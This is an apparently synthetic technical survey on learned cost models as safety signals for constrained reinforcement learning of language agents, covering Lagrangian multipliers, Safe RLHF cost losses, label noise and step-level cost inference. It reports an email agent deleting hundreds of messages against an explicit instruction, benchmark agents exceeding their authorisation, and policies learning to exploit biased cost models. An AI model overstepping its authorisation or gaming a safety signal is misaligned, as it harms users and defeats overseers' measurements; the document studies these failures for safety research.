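# Learned cost models as safety signals for language agents: label noise, judge bias and exploitation

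## Constrained reinforcement learning and the missing cost signal

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn reward while keeping a separate quantity, the cost, within a fixed budget. The cost usually stands for harm or rule-breaking. Much of the research uses simulated robots, for which the simulator can compute the cost exactly. Language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by writing text and calling software tools, rarely have an exact measure of cost.

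In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest which messages in an inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages anyway, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Yue attributed this to the size of the inbox, which caused the agent to condense its working history and lose the instruction. To train this behaviour away, a developer would need a number measuring the harm done by each deletion. The mail server doesn't provide one, because it carries out approved and unapproved deletions in the same way.

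### Reward, cost and budget

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. For a language agent, the policy is the model. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats reasoning, tool calls and final answers as tokens that a single model samples given the text so far. An episode is one run of a task from request to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in it. Each step receives a reward r, which measures progress on the task, and a cost c, which measures harm and is normally zero if the step was harmless.

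The standard formal frame is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

where the sums run over the steps of an episode, E is the average over everything random (the request, the model's sampling, the tools' replies) and d is the budget. Many versions also discount later steps, which makes no difference to the argument here.

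The meaning of d depends on the units of the cost. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, call a policy safe when its cost per episode stays below 25. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use costs that are 1 if a trajectory breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the budget is the allowed rate of violations, and a budget of 0.01 allows violations in one trajectory out of a hundred. If c is 1 for each unauthorised deletion by the email agent and d is 0.1, the agent may make one such deletion per ten episodes, on average.

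### The multiplier

Most algorithms turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one by charging for the cost. They train the policy on r − λc, where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. This is the Lagrangian form of the problem (in full, E[Σ r] − λ(E[Σ c] − d)). Nobody has to guess the right price, because the algorithm adjusts it after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

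Here η is the step size. Suppose λ is 0.5, η is 2, and the last batch averaged 0.3 unauthorised deletions per episode against a budget of 0.1. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.9. If an unauthorised deletion gains the agent 0.7 in reward by finishing the job sooner, its net value was 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 before the update and is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 after it, so training now discourages it. If the next batch averages 0.05, λ falls to 0.8 and the penalty for each deletion shrinks accordingly.

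This works only if the policy adapts faster than the multiplier λ, so *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the policy on a fast timescale and λ on a slow one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a multiplier that lags behind the policy's behaviour makes the penalty first too weak and then too strong, so that training swings between violations and excessive caution.

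That problem arises even when the cost is exact. Errors in measuring the cost cause a worse one. Suppose the true average cost in the first batch was 0.3 but the instrument measured 0.05. The multiplier then falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when it should have risen to 0.9. The algorithm has worked correctly on a wrong number and reduced the penalty for unauthorised deletions.

### What the usual guarantee covers

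*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves a strong version of the usual guarantee for problems with finitely many states and actions. If the learner starts with a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, the paper's first algorithm keeps every policy it tries within the budget, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses. The total reward it forgoes while learning grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. If such a policy exists but the learner isn't given it, a second algorithm keeps the total excess over the budget bounded however long training lasts.

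Even "zero violation" in this sense refers to expected cost. An email agent that commits no violations in 99 episodes and makes ten unauthorised deletions in the hundredth averages 0.1 deletions per episode and meets its budget. So does an agent that makes one such deletion in every tenth episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to this measure because it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal.

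The gap widens if costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, a method for chat models that scores safe answers below zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, but the second answer is still unsafe. The paper calls this safety compensation and reports observing it on single responses. A model whose average cost was already under the limit still gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the prompts, and further training on the average constraint did not reduce them. Unsafe answers did become less common when training counted only the positive part of each cost, so that very safe answers could not offset unsafe ones. Stricter constraints exist for agents too, including limits on every state the agent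 visits, but bounding the expected total remains the most common choice.

The guarantee also assumes that measurement errors average out. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the learner observes the true cost plus random noise with a mean of zero. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) makes the same assumption, and the proofs depend on it. The algorithm estimates the cost of an action by averaging its past observations, and the margin of uncertainty shrinks with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as much data narrows it tenfold. If the measured cost is consistently a third too low for some kind of action, more data narrows the margin around the wrong figure.

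*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) relies on an equivalent condition, an unbiased estimate of each constrained quantity. Its theorem covers the whole run of behaviour while the multiplier keeps updating, but does not guarantee that the policy from any one moment of that run is close to optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must divide its time between regions, and no fixed set of weights is enough to ensure that it learns to do so. If a developer stops training and releases the last version of a language agent, the theorem therefore does not guarantee that this version is close to optimal.

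### Where the cost comes from

In CRAX the simulator tracks the position and speed of every body, so it can emit a cost of 1 when the robot hits an obstacle, exceeds a speed limit or touches the ground with a forbidden limb. The measured cost is the true cost because the designers defined harm as those events. Some costs of language agents are also known exactly, such as the price of a tool call, which *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* limits. The problem is still hard with an exact cost, and none of the seven safe-learning methods that Tomilin and colleagues compared was best on all tasks. However, the training log does show when a robot exceeds its cost budget.

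An action's type is a poor substitute for that cost signal in an inbox. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 served the user's stated goals and 7 went beyond them. Both groups included spending money, sending or publishing information, and deleting things. Assigning a cost of 1 to every deletion would therefore also penalize deletions that served the user's goals.

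Visible damage is no better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, begin with a case much like Yue's, except that the agent deletes only promotional messages and the user loses nothing of value. They count it as a breach all the same, because the user had asked for suggestions. Their benchmark ran agents through 286 tasks for a total of 6,864 trajectories, and the agents overstepped their authorisation in 19.2% of them. On matched tasks the rate was 17.9% where overstepping did direct harm and 20.8% where it did none, so a cost tied to damage would pass over a large share of the breaches. (These are tests of finished models. Nobody trained them under a budget here.)

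Zhang and colleagues scored the runs with fixed programs that detect changes to files. For actions whose meaning matters, such as a forum post made from the user's account, they used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. For each task, the judge had a list of the specific actions that would count as overstepping. A training run would seldom have such a list, and over millions of episodes an agent will do things that nobody listed. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), which treats text generation as a CMDP with words as actions, notes that constraints on language are generally hard to specify by hand because they are complex and depend on context. Some harm also occurs only after the episode ends. For example, a public link to a folder does no harm until a stranger opens it, perhaps weeks later.

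Developers therefore train a classifier, or prompt an LLM judge, to estimate the cost. Either one is a cost model, and its output is the measured cost. The true cost is the harm the designers want to limit, whether or not anything measures it. A judge can also supply part of the definition of harm, as in *LCO* (2026). The prompt there gives the judge the task, some possible safety constraints and the agent's trajectory, and instructs it to work out what safety means in that context and return a verdict of 0 or 1.

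### Why a cost needs an absolute level

A cost model needs a fixed zero point, so it is more than a reward model with the sign reversed. Developers commonly train reward models on comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers. The usual statistical model (Bradley–Terry) makes the probability of each choice depend only on the difference between the two scores. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding the same constant to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so the data cannot fix the zero point. This is harmless for a reward, because adding five to every trajectory's total does not change which policy is best. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between scores can affect which policy is best, but the overall level still has no effect.

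A budget compares the average cost with a fixed number, so a cost model has to get the size of the costs right as well as their order. Suppose four equally likely trajectories have true costs of 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the budget is 2. The average is 3, so the policy is over budget. A cost model that outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 ranks all four correctly and even identifies the one trajectory above the limit, but its average is 1.5, so the multiplier goes down when it should go up. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that cost models trained on comparisons typically err in this direction. One violation tends to lead to others, as when a robot that has hit an obstacle stays in a dangerous spot, so true costs have a long upper tail that the learned scores compress. Their experiments use standard control benchmarks, but the same pattern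 appeared in Yue's inbox, where the agent deleted hundreds of messages once the instruction was gone.

The distinction matters for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It uses the group average as a baseline, so it needs no second network to predict the expected reward. Four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one update. Girgis and colleagues adapt GRPO to constraints by standardising reward and cost separately within each group before combining them with the multiplier. Combining them first would mean that a change in one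 multiplier also altered the relative weight of the reward and the other constraints. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies the method to a language agent that makes clinical decisions, with one constraint on safety and another on diagnostic cost.

Subtracting the group average removes the level of the cost from the policy update. If a cost model underestimates every cost by 0.2, the cost scores don't change, and the error enters training only through the multiplier update, the only step that compares cost with d. If the model gives every response in a group the same cost, for instance because it misses the violation in all of them, the cost scores are all zero and the policy learns nothing about safety from that group.

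### How a cost model goes wrong

A cost model that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm marks a harmless step as a violation, and its rate α is the share of harmless steps flagged. A missed violation marks a real violation as harmless, and its rate β is the share of violations missed. The term "false positive" is ambiguous because it means a false alarm in papers where "harmful" is the positive class, but a missed violation in papers where "safe" is the positive class. A low false-positive rate therefore shows that few violations get through only under the second usage.

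Random error is the mildest case. The same deletion gets different labels on different occasions, or two careful annotators disagree about it, for reasons unrelated to what the agent did. Even this error generally violates the theorems' assumption of zero-mean noise. With a 0/1 cost, mislabeling a harmless step always raises the cost, and mislabeling a violation always lowers it. These errors cancel only by coincidence, so the budget that training enforces generally differs from the one the designer set.

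When bias is systematic, the errors depend on the content being judged. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) notes that human labellers may prefer longer answers because they look more helpful, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A cost model with a similar bias might score an unauthorised deletion as harmless whenever it comes with a courteous explanation. Collecting more judgements from the same source does not correct this error.

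Exploitation begins when the policy trains against the cost model. If courteous explanations lower the measured cost, training makes them more common without reducing unauthorised deletions. This requires no intent to deceive, because training selects for whatever scores well. The missed-violation rate then rises during training, and a β that developers measured on an earlier policy no longer describes the current agent.

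## Cost models trained on human judgements of harm

The usual method for learning a cost from people comes from work on chat models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a chat model on people's preferences. Its chat model answered single questions and used no tools, so an episode was one response and the cost model scored it once, at the end.

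### Two kinds of label

An ordinary preference label mixes helpfulness with harm. Suppose someone asks how to become a serial killer, and one answer is a refusal while the other is complete and well organised. Workers who have to pick the better answer must decide for themselves how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues asked for the two judgements separately. Workers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, theft and breaches of privacy. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

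The 70 workers had passed a test that most of the roughly 200 candidates failed. They agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%), but they still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements.

The cost model was a copy of the language model LLaMA-7B with a new final layer that outputs one number, C. For a pair of answers a and b, where workers judged a the more harmful, training minimises

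−log σ(C_a − C_b) − log σ(s_a C_a) − log σ(s_b C_b)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry comparison, which is small when a scores well above b. The other two are sign terms, which are small when unsafe answers score above zero and safe answers score below it.

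### Where zero comes from

If a model gives two safe answers costs of −1 and −3, the comparison term is 0.13 and the sign terms add 0.36, for a total of 0.49. Adding 4 to both costs makes them 3 and 1, so the model now scores both safe answers as unsafe. Only the sign terms penalise this error, rising to 4.36, while the comparison term stays at 0.13 because the gap is still 2.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that, with comparisons alone, the missing constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to sum to zero. This works for ranking but not for a safety budget, because ten harmless answers and ten dangerous ones would both have an average cost of zero. Dai and colleagues instead set zero at the cost of an imaginary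 answer on the border between safe and unsafe, so each sign term works like a comparison with that answer.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, train the policy directly on cost comparisons, without a cost model, but their algorithm still needs human safety labels to update the multiplier. It samples answers from the current policy and asks several people whether each one is safe. It assumes that the probability of an "unsafe" verdict is σ(C), where C is the answer's cost, so if three people in ten call an answer unsafe, its estimated cost is log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. Asking people during training is expensive, so in their experiments Du and colleagues either fixed the multiplier or took the costs from a cost model that Dai's team had released.

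On that assumption, a cost of zero means that half of the annotators would call the answer unsafe. The scale measures how likely people are to object to an answer, not how much harm it would do. An answer that everyone recognises as mildly improper can therefore receive a higher cost than a dangerous one that divides opinion.

### Training against the learned cost

Ideally, Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score at or below zero. They found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and constrained the average instead, with a budget of 0 in the first of three rounds and −3 in the other two. A negative budget makes sense here because safe answers have negative costs. Their multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

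ln λ ← ln λ + ηλ(average cost − budget)

With λ = 1, η = 0.04, a budget of −3 and an average cost of −1, ln λ rises from 0 to 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. The average cost is below zero, which counts as safe, but the penalty still grows because the cost is above the budget. The team also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable multiplier on helpfulness and harmlessness together, as judged by GPT-4.

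Between rounds, researchers wrote prompts to attack the latest model, and the team gathered new labels and trained a new cost model. On held-out data, the cost models ranked pairs correctly 74% to 76% of the time. They put answers on the correct side of zero 95.62% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the next two, after the attack prompts were added. By the workers' labels, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after the third round. These results are for a small model from early 2023 and matter now mainly because later methods reuse the loss, the data or the released cost models.

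A limit on average cost can still let many unsafe answers through, as Peng and colleagues found. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, scored several models with this kind of cost model. For a limit of zero, they picked as best a model with an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70 around that average. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, nearly half of that model's answers would be on the unsafe side of zero.

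### Do comparisons drown out the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the loss used to train the cost model. If people rank k answers to a prompt, they produce k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k safe/unsafe labels, so ten answers give 45 comparisons and 10 labels. Even when two answers are both harmless, a comparison trains the model to give one of them a higher cost. They argue that enough of these comparisons will push a safe answer's cost above zero.

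Their counterexample has a very safe answer, whose cost they fix at −0.9, and a slightly less safe one with cost C. People label both safe. There are N comparisons, all of which rate the second answer as more harmful, and K labels that call it safe. The parts of the loss that involve C are

−N log σ(C + 0.9) − K log σ(−C)

and they are smallest where

σ(C) = (N/K) × (1 − σ(C + 0.9))

The left side is how strongly the labels pull C down, and the right side is how strongly the comparisons pull it up. For five answers, N/K is 2, which gives C ≈ 0.12, so the model would score a safe answer as unsafe.

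The arithmetic is right, but it counts each label once. Dai's loss includes the sign terms of both answers with every comparison, so five answers give 10 comparisons and 20 sign terms, and the ratio is two sign terms per comparison for any number of answers. In the example, each comparison now comes with one sign term for the less safe answer. The condition becomes σ(C) = 1 − σ(C + 0.9), so C = −0.45 for any N.

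This holds beyond the example. Suppose the model could set each answer's cost freely, and the safe answer with the highest cost were above zero. Each of its sign terms would pull its cost down with a force (the slope of the loss) of more than one half. A comparison pulls the cost up only when people rated the answer more harmful than the other one. If the rankings agree with the labels, that other answer is also safe and its cost is no higher, so each such comparison pulls up with a force of at most one half. The net pull is therefore downward, and training would lower the cost until it was no longer positive.

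However, the weights matter. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to models that take images, multiplies the sign terms by an adjustable weight. In the example, C rises above zero when that weight drops below about 0.58. Counting each label once among five answers is equivalent to a weight of 0.5, so the counterexample works by a small margin.

The argument also depends on holding the very safe answer's score at −0.9. If both scores can move, costs of −10 and −20 satisfy the labels and the comparisons almost perfectly at any weighting. The two conflict only if something keeps scores small, such as the penalty on large scores that Dai and colleagues added after the first round, or if some labels contradict the rankings. With a third of safety judgements in dispute, contradictions are likely. A real network also can't set each score independently. Safe answers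 may well score above zero in practice, but under the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down, adding answers doesn't necessarily make this worse.

Their accuracy figures don't suggest that the comparisons outweigh the labels either. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds got 85.83% of signs and 70.44% of rankings right. With the same kind of loss and 30,000 examples, Ji and colleagues got 89.7% and 80.4%. Signs may be easier to predict than rankings, but if the comparisons outweighed the labels, sign accuracy should drop first.

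### Checks against human verdicts

Pandit and colleagues also tested the Safe RLHF cost model, and their case is stronger here. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, a false-alarm rate α of 91%. Its overall accuracy was 58%, far below the roughly 85% that Dai and colleagues reported. A difference in scaling or cut-off might explain part of the gap, because the scores Pandit and colleagues report for this model lie between 0 and 1, whereas its raw scores are unbounded and often reach 10 or more in either direction. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 91% is weak evidence about the loss.

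In a separate test, they generated answers to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF model and with their own model, scored both sets with both cost models, and had experts judge the same answers.

| Answers from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF model | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF model | Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 72 |
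| Pandit and colleagues' model | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| Pandit and colleagues' model | Pandit and colleagues | 898 | 842 | 56 |

When either cost model passed an answer, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, but the two models passed different numbers of answers. At least 714 of the Safe RLHF model's answers were safe, and the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 86 of them, so α, the share of safe answers it flagged as harmful, was at least 88%. Training on that signal penalises a policy for harm it hasn't done, and the multiplier keeps rising.

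By the counts, the eightfold gain was in passing safe responses, although Pandit and colleagues present it as a gain in identifying unsafe ones. The new cost model also missed a larger share of violations. If at least 714 answers were safe, at most 286 were unsafe, and the new cost model passed 72 of those. Its missed-violation rate β was therefore at least 25%, while the old model's was at most 11%. On answers from Pandit and colleagues' own model, the new cost model's β was at least 35%. Missed violations are the more worrying error for a budget meant to limit harm, because the multiplier never responds to them.

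Pandit and colleagues blame the false alarms on keywords. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says this is impossible without a lockpick and the character should call a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this response 0.80, while theirs scored it 0.005. An explanation of how forensic laboratories detect poison scored 0.598 and 0.02 respectively. Even a refusal to explain how to trick officials into revealing government data scored 0.70 on the older model, apparently because the refusal called the practice "dangerous" and "unethical".

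The examples are consistent with the explanation that alarming words cause the false alarms, but they don't prove it. A cost model that flags nine safe answers in ten will flag most safe answers whether or not they contain the word "poison". Isolating the effect of the words would require changing them while keeping the meaning fixed. Pandit and colleagues used XSTest, a public test set that includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words. Of a Safe RLHF model's answers to these prompts, the old cost model classified 18 as correct, human judges 221 and the new cost model 225. These results confirm that the old model raises false alarms on such prompts, but without a comparison to similar prompts free of alarming words, they can't show that the words are the cause.

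### Labels without comparisons

Pandit and colleagues' alternative doesn't use comparisons. They trained the top six layers of a later chat model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, and a new output layer on 2,500 prompts and answers, each labelled safe or unsafe. The output is a number between 0 and 1. Because no score is negative, safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the average cost is also the expected share of unsafe answers, which makes a budget much easier to interpret.

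It did better as a training signal in their tests. They trained policies with each cost model and had people judge the answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests for harmful content. Changing only the cost model raised the share of safe answers from 57.0% to 71.0%. Also replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty raised it to 91.5%.

Dai and colleagues had found the opposite, that harmlessness improved much less when the cost was a plain safety classifier's raw output than when they used their combined loss. Neither experiment is enough to tell which loss is better. Pandit and colleagues changed the loss, the labels and the underlying model together, and their starting model had already been through safety training. Comparisons between answers may still be useful for ordering those on the same side of zero, whereas a classifier may give every unsafe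 answer a score near 1, even when some are less harmful than others. Pandit and colleagues list the lack of degrees of harm as a limitation.

Absolute labels can be hard to collect, too. Ji and colleagues found that annotators shown an image with a text looked at different parts of the image and disagreed about whether the combination was safe. The researchers switched to graded labels of minor, moderate and severe harm to reduce the inconsistency.

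Pandit and colleagues leave less to annotators' judgement by using a simpler rule, under which an answer is unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's stated or presumed purpose. One prompt asks how citizens in a dystopian plot could smuggle information past surveillance, and the answer suggests codes, messages hidden in art, encrypted networks and meetings in person. Human annotators labelled it "unsafe". The new cost model gives it 0.994, higher than the 0.839 from the model they criticise for overreacting. Their annotation guide allows educational explanations, so annotators still have to decide when an explanation becomes usable help.

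They chose this rule to put safety first, and left for later work the answers whose safety depends on intent. The rule would not suit an agent like the one in Yue's inbox, where the deletions were violations only because of what the user had asked.

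## Assigning a cost to each step of an agent's work

A cost model for chat scores one finished answer. An email agent might list folders, open messages, delete some and report back, taking fifty steps in all, most of them harmless. Checking the episode against a budget requires only its total cost, but training also has to work out which steps to discourage. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

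An agent can make a mistake several steps before it causes any harm. Suppose an agent misreads "suggest which messages to delete" at step 3, selects 200 messages at step 10 and deletes them at step 11. A cost model can assign the whole cost to step 11, because reinforcement learning can pass the penalty back to the earlier choices that led to the deletion. But its input must include the user's instruction for it to classify the deletion as a violation.

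### Text games with a known cost

Few text environments have a true cost for every step, so researchers can rarely check a learned cost against the real one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built an environment that does have these costs from 25 text adventure games that Infocom made in the 1980s. Annotators spent six months searching more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking those that run when something morally significant happens. Each mark has a severity from 1 to 3, with 3 for killing a person, 2 for theft and 1 for trespassing. When two annotators labelled the same 42 scenarios, they agreed on severity 95% of the time. The action that triggers a marked line incurs the cost, and an episode's true cost is the sum of the severities of all harm to others.

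In these games, a small language model (GPT-2) proposed actions, and a second network learned which of them raised the game score. For the main experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the annotations out of training and instead gave the agent an "artificial conscience", a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on short descriptions of everyday moral situations. Its only input was the proposed action, written as a sentence such as "I take the lamp", with no information about whose lamp it was. They set its threshold to give a false-alarm rate α of 10% on a separate set of actions. The classifier was weak, scoring the harmful action higher in 72.5% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless action, compared with 50% for guessing.

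One method subtracted 10 from the estimated value of any action the conscience classifier flagged, which in effect banned it. A second method subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent took a flagged action. Both methods were then repeated with the true annotations in place of the classifier.

| Cost signal | Use | Harm per episode | Game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
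| Learned | Ban | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True | Ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Learned | Penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| True | Penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The learned signal cut harm by 39% when used as a ban, compared with 96% for the true signal. (The paper's text gives 64% for the learned signal, which doesn't match its table.) When used as a penalty, the learned signal cut harm by 31% and the true signal by 60%. The learned signal achieved about two-fifths of the true signal's reduction as a ban and about half as a penalty.

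The penalty is closer to constrained reinforcement learning because it works like a multiplier fixed at 0.5. Even with a perfect cost signal, the agent still caused 1.26 units of harm per episode at that setting. If the harm budget had been lower than 1.26, an adjustable multiplier would have increased.

A budget also depends on how harms of different severity are added together. With a different conscience, trained to rate how pleasant a situation is, the agent did more total harm (2.44) than with the main one but less of the most severe kind (0.040 per episode against 0.054). Expert walkthroughs that finish the games averaged 14.12 units of harm, since many of the puzzles involve harm. A budget of zero would probably make most of the games impossible to finish.

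These models are far weaker than current ones, and the agents completed less than 4% of the games, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a modern judge would do. The comparison is still the right one to make because it changed only the cost signal and kept the agent and the penalty the same.

### Inferring step costs from trajectory labels

Outside a game, nobody can annotate the source code of everything an agent might affect. A cheaper option is to show an evaluator a whole trajectory and ask whether anything unsafe happened in it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, developed a method called RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback) that turns such answers into step costs. The evaluator labels a trajectory, or a segment of one, unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. If each step has its own probability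 of being safe, then

P(trajectory safe) = ∏ P(step safe)

where ∏ means multiplying over all the steps. For 20 steps that are each safe with probability 0.99, the product is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. The trajectory therefore has an 18% chance of containing a violation, and the expected number of violations is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

RLSF gives a step a cost of 1 if its probability of being safe is below one half, and 0 otherwise. All 20 steps therefore get a cost of 0, and so does the episode. With a budget of 0.1 violations per episode, the multiplier would go down even though the expected cost under the model's own probabilities is 0.2, twice the budget. Adding up the probabilities of harm, without the threshold, would have given an episode cost of 0.2.

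Fitting the product directly to the labels is difficult, because it shrinks towards zero on long trajectories. At 0.95 per step, 500 steps give less than one in a hundred billion, and the updates to the model become unstable. RLSF avoids this by copying the trajectory's label onto every step and training an ordinary classifier. The best possible solution to that simpler problem is

P(step safe) = appearances in safe trajectories / all appearances

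Suppose an evaluator labels ten runs of an email agent, and the four unsafe runs each contain an unauthorised deletion. The deletion appears only in unsafe runs, so its probability of being safe is 0 and its cost is 1. The agent opens the inbox once in every run, so that step's probability of being safe is 0.6 and its cost is 0. If six of the ten runs had been unsafe, that probability would have been 0.4 and the cost would have been 1.

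In this scheme a harmless step can look like a violation, but a violation can't look harmless. Chirra and colleagues use this to prove that the inferred cost is an upper bound on the true cost, so any policy that meets the budget on the inferred cost also meets it on the true one. The proof assumes that

- the evaluator never makes a mistake;
- the labelled data include every combination of state and action;
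- the classifier reaches the exact optimum;
- the policy stays fixed while the two costs are compared.

It also treats each step's true cost as 0 or 1. These assumptions rule out the 20-step problem, because a real violation would get a probability of 0 rather than 0.99.

These conditions are hard to meet for a language agent. Its state is all the text so far, which almost never repeats exactly, so the classifier has to generalise from similar texts instead of counting how often each state appears. Evaluators also overlook violations. If they miss a certain kind of deletion in six of every ten runs where it is the only violation, the deletion's probability of being safe rises to 0.6 and its inferred cost drops to zero, so that cost is no longer an upper bound.

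Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on simulated robots and cars, using a script with access to the true cost to supply the labels. In seven of the eleven robot tasks, one label covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. In the other four, the robot touched small obstacles so briefly that a label on the whole episode gave too little information about which step was unsafe, so the script labelled every step. For one of these tasks, it labelled about 7,900 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, or up to nearly 8 million steps, far more than people could label. The driving tasks needed step labels too, because the untrained policy drove so badly that almost every long segment would have been unsafe.

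In seven of the eleven robot tasks, RLSF with those labels earned roughly 80% or more of the reward of the best run with a known cost. It went slightly over budget in one task, as did the method with a known cost.

Overestimates can persist during training because the policy avoids a harmless step whose estimated cost is too high, and so collects no feedback that would correct the error. If the estimate is too low, the policy keeps taking the step, which gives the evaluator more chances to label it. The team raised the budget to compensate for the overestimates, and performance improved. The guarantee still holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, and nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance.

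### When the budget is unknown too

RLSF assumes that the designers know the budget. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, drop that assumption. Their labels record only whether a trajectory stayed within a limit that the learner never sees. After each step, the model estimates the probability that the trajectory so far is within the limit, and the step's score is the new estimate divided by the previous one:

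score of step t = P(safe up to t) / P(safe up to t − 1)

Multiplying these scores cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves the probability for the whole trajectory. The formula resembles RLSF's product, but each score here measures how much a step changed the estimated probability for the trajectory, not how likely the step itself was to be safe.

That difference shifts the cost toward the violation that crosses the limit. Suppose the estimate drops from 1.00 to 0.99 at the first violation and from 0.90 to 0.09 at the one that crosses the limit. The scores are 0.99 and 0.10. Training uses their negative logarithms as costs, so the first violation costs 0.01 and the later one 2.3, even if both did the same harm. Low and Kumar observed this pattern in experiments with a true limit of 25 violations. The inferred cost was usually highest in the five steps after the total passed 25, with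 smaller peaks near other violations. Costs assigned this way predict the labels well but don't measure the harm of each step.

The output is a probability, so it has an absolute meaning. The method aims for at least 90% of trajectories to be safe, and enforces this by requiring the average sum of the log scores to be at least log 0.9. Without discounting, that condition is stricter than the 90% target and would guarantee it if the probabilities were right. However, the training objective discounts later steps. The log scores are never positive, so shrinking them makes the condition easier to meet, and meeting it no longer guarantees the target. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a violation at step 200 counts for 13% of its full weight.

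The method kept the average cost below 25 in all 12 simulated control tasks, again with a script supplying the labels. A simpler version, which learned a cost for each step and a budget for their total, failed on several tasks and averaged 284 violations on one. Low and Kumar point to the familiar problem that adding the same constant to the learned budget and the total learned cost changes none of the predictions.

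### Guards that judge one tool call

Unlike either of these methods, a language model can read a request and often tell whether an action fits it. Step-level guard models use this ability to rate each tool call before it runs, so they have to recognise harm from the plan alone.

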